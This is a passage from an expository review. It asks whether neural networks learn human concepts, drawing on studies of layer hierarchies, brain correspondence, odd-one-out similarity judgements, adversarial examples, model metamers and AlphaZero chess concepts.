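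1. For a concept such as "mammal", use gradients to find the positions in a layer that matter most to it.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the activations at those positions from those for other concepts and for the background.
3. Score each unit by how much it adds to the classifier, averaged over many random sets of other units it might work with.

In VGG-19, the classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of 0.04 at the fifth convolutional layer and about 0.8 at the fourteenth. In the fourteenth layer, unit 445 contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Unit 199 contributed to "mammal" and "bird" but also to "car", and the classifier for birds responded to the wheels of cars.

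The result for "mammal" supports the explanation based on appearance, but it is weak evidence about whether layers follow a human order of concepts. Wang and colleagues read "animal" and "canine" from the same layer, so neither came before the other. It is also unclear which should come first. If layers go from concrete to abstract, "husky" should come before "animal", but the network is trained to output "husky", so "husky" has to come last. The popular view merges two different hierarchies, one from parts to wholes and one from specific to general kinds.

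The network may also not have learned "mammal" as a category. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a linear classifier can detect many mammals by adding up evidence for fur, snouts and particular breeds. Comparing WordNet's categories with arbitrary groups of the same number of classes would help test this. If "mammal" were much easier to detect than a random mixture of spaniels, kettles and lorries, the network would have grouped mammals together, though perhaps only because they look alike. Wang and colleagues also note that their method can't find a concept that is missing from the tree.

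### Layers and the visual cortex

The order of a network's layers can also be compared with the order of visual areas in the brain. Visual signals pass from V1, where many cells respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where cells respond to complex shapes and objects. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that the top layer of a network trained to recognise objects best predicted the activity of inferior temporal cells in monkeys, while an intermediate layer best predicted V4. Güçlü and van Gerven extended this to people in 2015. For each small region of a brain scan, they fitted a weighted sum of each layer's activations to predict the region's response to photographs, and noted which layer predicted it best. Later visual areas tended to be best predicted by later layers.

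This agreement is impressive, since nobody trained the networks to resemble a brain. But the evidence is correlational, and receptive fields grow from stage to stage in both systems, so a layer may match a brain area largely because both respond to similarly sized parts of the image.

Later work has weakened the case considerably. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka et al., 2021) measured how well the order of layers in 29 trained networks matched the order of visual areas in the brain. Networks that were better at recognising images tended to match less well, so better recognition doesn't require a closer match. The match seemed to depend partly on a design in which layers follow one another in a single path and combine information from wide areas of the image.

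Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, set a stricter test. They reasoned that if a layer corresponds to a brain area, the network should still give the right answer when the layer's activations are replaced with activity recorded from that area. This tests something close to Freiesleben's functional role, whereas the earlier studies tested something closer to co-activation. In three datasets, activity from every area they tested along this pathway, including the early visual areas, worked best as a replacement for later layers. Sexton and Love suggest that the brain sends information about objects back from late areas to early ones. On this account, the cortex doesn't strictly separate simple and complex concepts, and a network that did would be unlike the brain.

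### The order of layers in language models

For text, the traditional order comes from the way linguists and engineers used to analyse a sentence: first the part of speech of each word, then the grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, claimed that BERT's layers follow this order on average. One of their measures gives a probe access to more and more layers and records how much each new layer improves its score:

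expected layer = Σ (layer number × improvement) / Σ improvement

Suppose a probe for parts of speech scores 80% from the word embeddings alone, 90% when it can also use layer 1, and 92% when it can also use layer 2. The improvements are 10 and 2 percentage points, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 2) / 12, or about 1.2. This calculation leaves out the words that the probe already got right from the embeddings.

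Even in the original study, the order held only on average. For individual sentences, the model could change an early classification, such as what kind of thing a name refers to, after later layers had resolved more of the meaning.

Critics also questioned the average. Another of the original measures lets a probe learn how much weight to give each layer. Fayyaz and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, warned that these weights can mislead because activations are larger in some layers than in others. Using a different measure, they found that, of two relatives of BERT, ELECTRA held linguistic information in deeper layers and XLNet in earlier ones. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original evidence and judged it inconclusive. They found stronger regularities when they also accounted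 for word position in the sentence and differences between training runs.

The tasks also differ in how much context they need, not only in complexity. A reader can often guess a word's part of speech from the word itself, but may have to look several sentences back to know what "she" refers to. An order from parts of speech to reference could therefore reflect the context each task needs, much as the order from edges to objects in VGG-16 partly reflects receptive field size. A fair test would compare simple and complex concepts that depend on equally distant words.

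Research on larger models has produced the same finding and has the same difficulty. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. The probes could usually solve simple tasks using shallow layers, but they could solve tasks that need inference only by using deeper layers. The researchers ranked the tasks by complexity themselves, and a task that needs inference generally also needs more steps of calculation.

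Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sum 3² − 2 to work out silently, a test that better separates a concept's complexity from the order of calculation. "Seven" appeared in later layers than "nine" because the model needed the nine first, not because seven is a more complex concept. In 3² + 7² − 51, which also equals seven, "nine" and "forty-nine" should both appear before "seven". In a sum that starts from seven and ends at nine, the order should reverse. The depth at which a concept appears would then depend on its place in the calculation, and a fixed ranking of concepts from simple to complex could not predict it.

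## Comparing the network's categories with people's

Nearly all the tests so far start from human concepts. Even activation maximisation and sparse autoencoders, which need no list of labels, rely on a person or a language model to name the result. These tests can show that a network has learned "wheel", but they find no match for a unit that perfectly tracks a concept people lack, just as they find none for a unit that tracks nothing.

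Researchers can look for such differences by comparing which objects people and networks group together, and by searching for images that one recognises and the other doesn't.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. They don't have to give a reason, so the researcher doesn't need to decide in advance which concepts are relevant. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and networks both choose the cake. With a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

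An image classifier can't directly pick the odd one out of three pictures, so researchers work out an answer from its activations. They calculate the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of pictures, then count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for fur and one for a sandy background, with activations of (1, 2) for the fox, (0, 2) for the starfish and (2, 0) for the cat. The cosine is 0.89 for fox and starfish, 0.45 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat, so the network's odd one out is the cat. Dividing the background unit's activations by four swaps the first two cosines, and the odd one out becomes the starfish. The layer had the information people use, but the background counted for too much.

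Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared a wide range of trained networks with people in this way. The human data were 1.46 million choices that 5,301 crowd workers had made among photographs from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 nameable objects. Random guessing would match a third of these choices. The best possible score is about 67%, because people often disagree. For example, if 15 out of 25 people shown a knife, a table and a candelabra choose the table, no prediction can match more than 60% of their answers.

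A network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to how often its choices matched people's (r = 0.099), and its architecture and number of parameters made little difference. The training objective and training data mattered much more. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives matched people's choices at quite different rates, and networks trained on captioned images or on very large, varied collections did best.

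Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation of each network's activations to some of the human choices, much as dividing the background unit by four changed the choice above. This improved the match with human choices about objects left out of the fitting, and with two other collections of human judgements. The best networks then matched 60% to 61.5% of choices, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the best possible score. So the activations contain much of the information people use, but the network weights it differently. As with any probe, though, the network itself may never use the new weights.

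Sorting the triplets by the property that best explained people's choices showed which concepts caused the errors. Networks matched people's choices well for food and animals but less well for sports-related and royal objects, especially if they had learned only from ImageNet. Even when people's choices about sports objects were very consistent, the ImageNet networks made many errors, while the networks trained on captioned images made almost none. One possible reason is that people group objects such as skis and a tennis ball by how they are used, even though they look nothing alike.

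### Different reasons for the same choice

A network can match a person's choice for a different reason. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, therefore looked for the properties behind the choices. They gave each object i a list of numbers wᵢ, none of them negative, that might measure how round it is or how closely it is related to food. The similarity of two objects is Sᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ, and the probability that i and j belong together, with k as the odd one out, is

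p(i, j | k) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

They fitted the numbers separately to 4.7 million human choices and to 20 million choices calculated from the last hidden layer of VGG-16. This gave 68 properties, or dimensions, for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network, judged whether it was visual (such as "green"), semantic (such as "food-related") or a mixture. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while a much larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captioned images.

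Correlations between the best-matched human and network dimensions reached 0.80, but even dimensions that seemed to correspond could differ in meaning. The human "animal" dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network's version was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Heat maps and images produced by activation maximisation had seemed to confirm the labels people gave the network's dimensions. The differences became apparent only when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with human ones.

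This comparison isn't entirely even, because people knew they were judging similarity, while VGG-16 had learned to classify photographs and the researchers calculated its choices. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people, like the network, rely mainly on visual properties when they are only recognising an object. If so, the network could still resemble human recognition while being a poor model of how people judge similarity.

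### Asking multimodal models, and training networks on human judgements

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues put the odd-one-out question directly to language models and to multimodal models, which also take images. They collected 4.7 million choices about the THINGS objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. Each model's choices yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and these grouped objects much as dimensions derived from people's choices do. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models matched people's choices better than the language-only models did.

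Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them. This supports the claim that networks learn human concepts. It is weaker evidence that those concepts arise naturally from learning to predict, because a language model learns from text in which people have already grouped foxes with cats, and it may have picked up the grouping from that text.

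In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained vision models to agree with people. They first adjusted one large model to predict the human choices in THINGS. They then used that model to produce AligNet, a much larger set of artificial judgements about ImageNet photographs, and trained other models on it. They also collected new human choices at three levels of detail.

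| Objects compared | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 82–94% for classifiers and image–text models | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score higher than people in the first row because the researchers compared them with the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share.

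Before AligNet training, classifiers already separated neighbouring categories about as well as people did, but they were much worse at judging which broad categories belong together. One vision transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and AligNet training moved the lizards closer to other animals. A classifier's original training doesn't require it to group lizards with other animals, only to distinguish them from other categories, such as lemons. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models trained on AligNet.

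AligNet training also helped models learn new categories from one example each, improving their accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. But in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), only one of three methods for making networks more human-like improved their accuracy on the learning tasks.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained multimodal language models to align with 66 dimensions derived from human choices. The models then agreed more with human similarity judgements and remained competitive on standard benchmarks. Like the AligNet results, this shows that networks can learn more human-like categories when researchers train them to, but ordinary training may not produce them.

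### When similarity scores mislead

Many comparisons between networks, people and brains use *representational similarity analysis*. A researcher measures how far apart the activations for each pair of images are in one system, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists of distances. Because the method compares only distances, the systems don't need the same number of units, but the method can't show which features produced the distances.

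Suppose one system detects wings and another detects sky. If both are shown two birds in the sky and two bicycles on a road, each outputs 1 for the birds and 0 for the bicycles. The distances between images are therefore the same in both systems, and their correlation is 1. If the images are instead a bird in the sky, a bird on the road, a bicycle on the road, and a bicycle held up against the sky, the first system groups the two birds, and the second groups the two images with sky. The correlation then falls to −0.5, even though neither system has changed.

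*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem with two artificial systems that apply very different known functions to their inputs. The two systems' distances between images are highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles but only weakly correlated for dogs and airplanes. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the chosen images a "modulation effect". They argue that the category structure of commonly used datasets makes misleadingly high scores quite likely.

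The same problem affects the odd-one-out task, because a network can separate a cake from a tapir and a sheep by using fur, legs or a field in the background. This doesn't mean that every reported agreement with people or brains is spurious. But a researcher who thinks a network shares a human concept should test it on images that show the concept without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without the concept.

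A low score can also mislead, because some of the mismatch may come from describing people's similarity judgements as distances. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that these judgements violate the rules that distances obey. For example, people may find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea, but a distance is the same in both directions.

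### Adversarial examples

Similarity judgements show that people and networks group recognisable objects differently. People and networks also differ in what they can detect, as shown by adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. In a well-known case that Freiesleben describes, adding noise too faint for people to see makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. He argues that this couldn't happen if networks had learned all and only human concepts.

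That conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a network might use human concepts but detect them badly. The noise could just trigger a flaw in its panda detector. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation, that the noise contains real evidence for the wrong class but people don't notice it.

They distinguish useful features from robust ones. Suppose the label y is 1 for sweaters and −1 for shoes, and let f(x) be the value of a feature of image x.

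- The feature is **useful** if the average of y·f(x) is positive.
- It is **robust** as well if the average stays positive when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every image.

Suppose a fine texture gives f = 0.2 for every sweater and −0.2 for every shoe, and an invisible change to a photograph can shift f by up to 0.5 in either direction. Let y be 1 for sweaters and −1 for shoes. The average of y·f(x) is 0.2 for ordinary photographs, so the texture is useful. After the worst change to each photograph, the average is −0.3, so the texture isn't robust. It still helps a network that only has to classify ordinary photographs, so training can lead the network to use it.

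To test whether networks do learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong.

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a trained network labels the photograph "cat".
3. Store the photograph with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do the same for the whole training set.
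5. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs, and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the second network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the normal photographs. If the small changes had merely exploited flaws in the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

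In a second version, the new label depended on the original class, so that every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would consistently mislabel dogs in the test. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the changes that people can't see.

This is the best evidence that networks can learn useful features that people don't use. It shows that these features are enough to classify many photographs, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them, since in ordinary training the network can also learn from visible shapes and parts. People might also be able to learn to understand a feature they don't notice. Freiesleben suggests that people may ignore the typical texture of sweaters because other cues are more predictive and easier to see from a distance.

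### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that works in the training data but not in general. Freiesleben cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The example shows how a network can give the right answers for the wrong reason. But Ribeiro and colleagues built the classifier that way on purpose in 2016, to see whether people would notice the fault, so it doesn't show how often shortcuts arise by accident.

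Invisible textures are evidence that a network uses features people don't, while shortcuts show that its categories can differ from people's even if all its features are human concepts. The husky classifier may have learned the concept of snow well, but it hasn't learned "husky", because it would label a husky standing in snow "wolf". Researchers can test for a suspected shortcut by changing a photograph's background but not the animal, and can often prevent the shortcut by adding such photographs to the training set.

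### Images that only the network recognises

An adversarial example changes the network's answer while the picture looks the same to people. *Model metamers* do roughly the opposite, since they keep the network's response the same while the picture changes. The name comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. In 2023, Feather and colleagues generated metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. They started from noise and searched for an input x′ that minimises

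‖a(x′) − a(x)‖²

where x is a natural image or sound and a gives the activations of a chosen layer. They kept the result only if the activations matched closely and the network still gave x′ the same label as x.

People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but with those made from late layers of most standard networks, they often did little better than guessing. The network responded in nearly the same way to a natural picture of a cat and to something like patterned noise in which people saw no cat. The same was true of networks trained without labels. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, but still harder than natural images.

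One objection to activation maximisation is that it drives a unit far beyond its normal range. Metamers avoid this problem because, in the layer that Feather and colleagues matched, a metamer produces almost the same activations as an ordinary photograph. Later layers therefore respond to the two images in almost the same way.

Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too. Many of the differences must therefore be specific to one network, rather than part of a set of concepts that networks share and people lack. If two networks agree on which photographs show cats but disagree about which noise counts as a cat, their categories differ in a way that tests on photographs would miss. Whether they still have the concept "cat" depends on how far beyond ordinary photographs one expects it to apply. Boge would probably call the networks' states functional concept proxies, since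 they work like the concept in one set of tasks and fail outside it.

### What transfer to new tasks shows

People who believe that networks learn human concepts often cite transfer learning. Developers regularly adapt a network trained on one task to another, such as a new kind of image classification, with little additional data. Freiesleben accepts this as evidence that networks learn more than patterns peculiar to one dataset. A feature that identified wolves only because every wolf in the training images stood on snow would be of little use for classifying flowers.

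But a feature can be reusable without being a human concept. The features in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also carried over from mislabelled photographs to ordinary ones, and from one network to another, although people couldn't see them. ImageNet accuracy generally predicts how well a network transfers to new tasks, as Muttenthaler and colleagues noted in their 2022 comparison, but the odd-one-out results show that it hardly predicts how closely the network's similarities match people's. If transfer depended mainly on having human concepts, we would expect networks that transfer better to match people more closely.

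The gains from AligNet training suggest that human-like categories can help a network transfer. This is compatible with the rest of the evidence, because a network may transfer well with either human or non-human features and transfer better with both.

### Does training on language replace the need to communicate?

Freiesleben and König expect image classifiers to differ from people partly because training a classifier involves no communication. Freiesleben adds that some human concepts may simply be social conventions. "Royal" is a plausible example, since nothing about how a crown and a throne look makes them belong together, and royal objects are among those that networks capture poorly.

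However, human communication does have some influence on an image classifier, because people chose its labels and its outputs are trained to match how people use words such as "husky" and "kettle". The argument is stronger for hidden layers, which can use any features that lead to the right label.

A model that predicts what people write has to learn the distinctions people draw, so training on text or captions should weaken the argument. Some results fit this. Networks trained on captioned images handled sports objects better than ImageNet networks did, and CLIP had a smaller visual bias than the other networks Mahner and colleagues tested. But the size and variety of the data, rather than language, could explain much of the improvement. In the 2022 comparison, a large vision transformer trained on about three billion labelled images, without captions, matched people's choices about as well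 as the captioned-image models did.

Language also conveys some parts of a concept better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. The models recovered features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. A model can learn from text that people give flowers as presents without learning what it is like to smell or hold a flower.

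Predicting people's words also differs from having to make oneself understood, because a text predictor can get the next word right using internal features that it never puts into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the directions tied to words made up only a small part of a concept's activations. Language training may therefore give a model human concepts for talking, while much of its other processing uses features that people have no words for.

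### Teaching a network's concepts to chess grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a useful test of both arguments because it learned chess only by playing against itself, without human games or any need to explain its moves. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. A network can therefore learn information that corresponds to human concepts without communicating, at least in a game whose rules and goal are the same for everyone.

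Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might lack. They proceeded in four steps.

1. They found positions where AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another, and looked for a sparse direction v that separates the two. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along the other, the requirement is v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻.
2. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the direction, and kept the direction only if this helped the weaker version choose the right moves in new positions.
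3. They removed directions that activations from human games could express as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining directions, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new puzzles based on the same directions.

All four players did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may be due to practice or to differences between the puzzles. The players also learned from examples, so they may have picked up a narrower rule that happens to suggest the same moves. This is the problem Räz raised about identifying a network's concepts from examples, except that here people are learning from the network.

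Unlike the earlier methods, this one starts from what distinguishes the network's decisions, and people try to learn the concept afterwards, so it can find concepts that no list of human labels contains. But the second step keeps only concepts that another network can learn from examples, so it may miss those that are hardest to teach. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts and can explain them to other players, the concepts now count as human by Freiesleben's definition, as high-low frequency detectors did once Olah and colleagues had described them.
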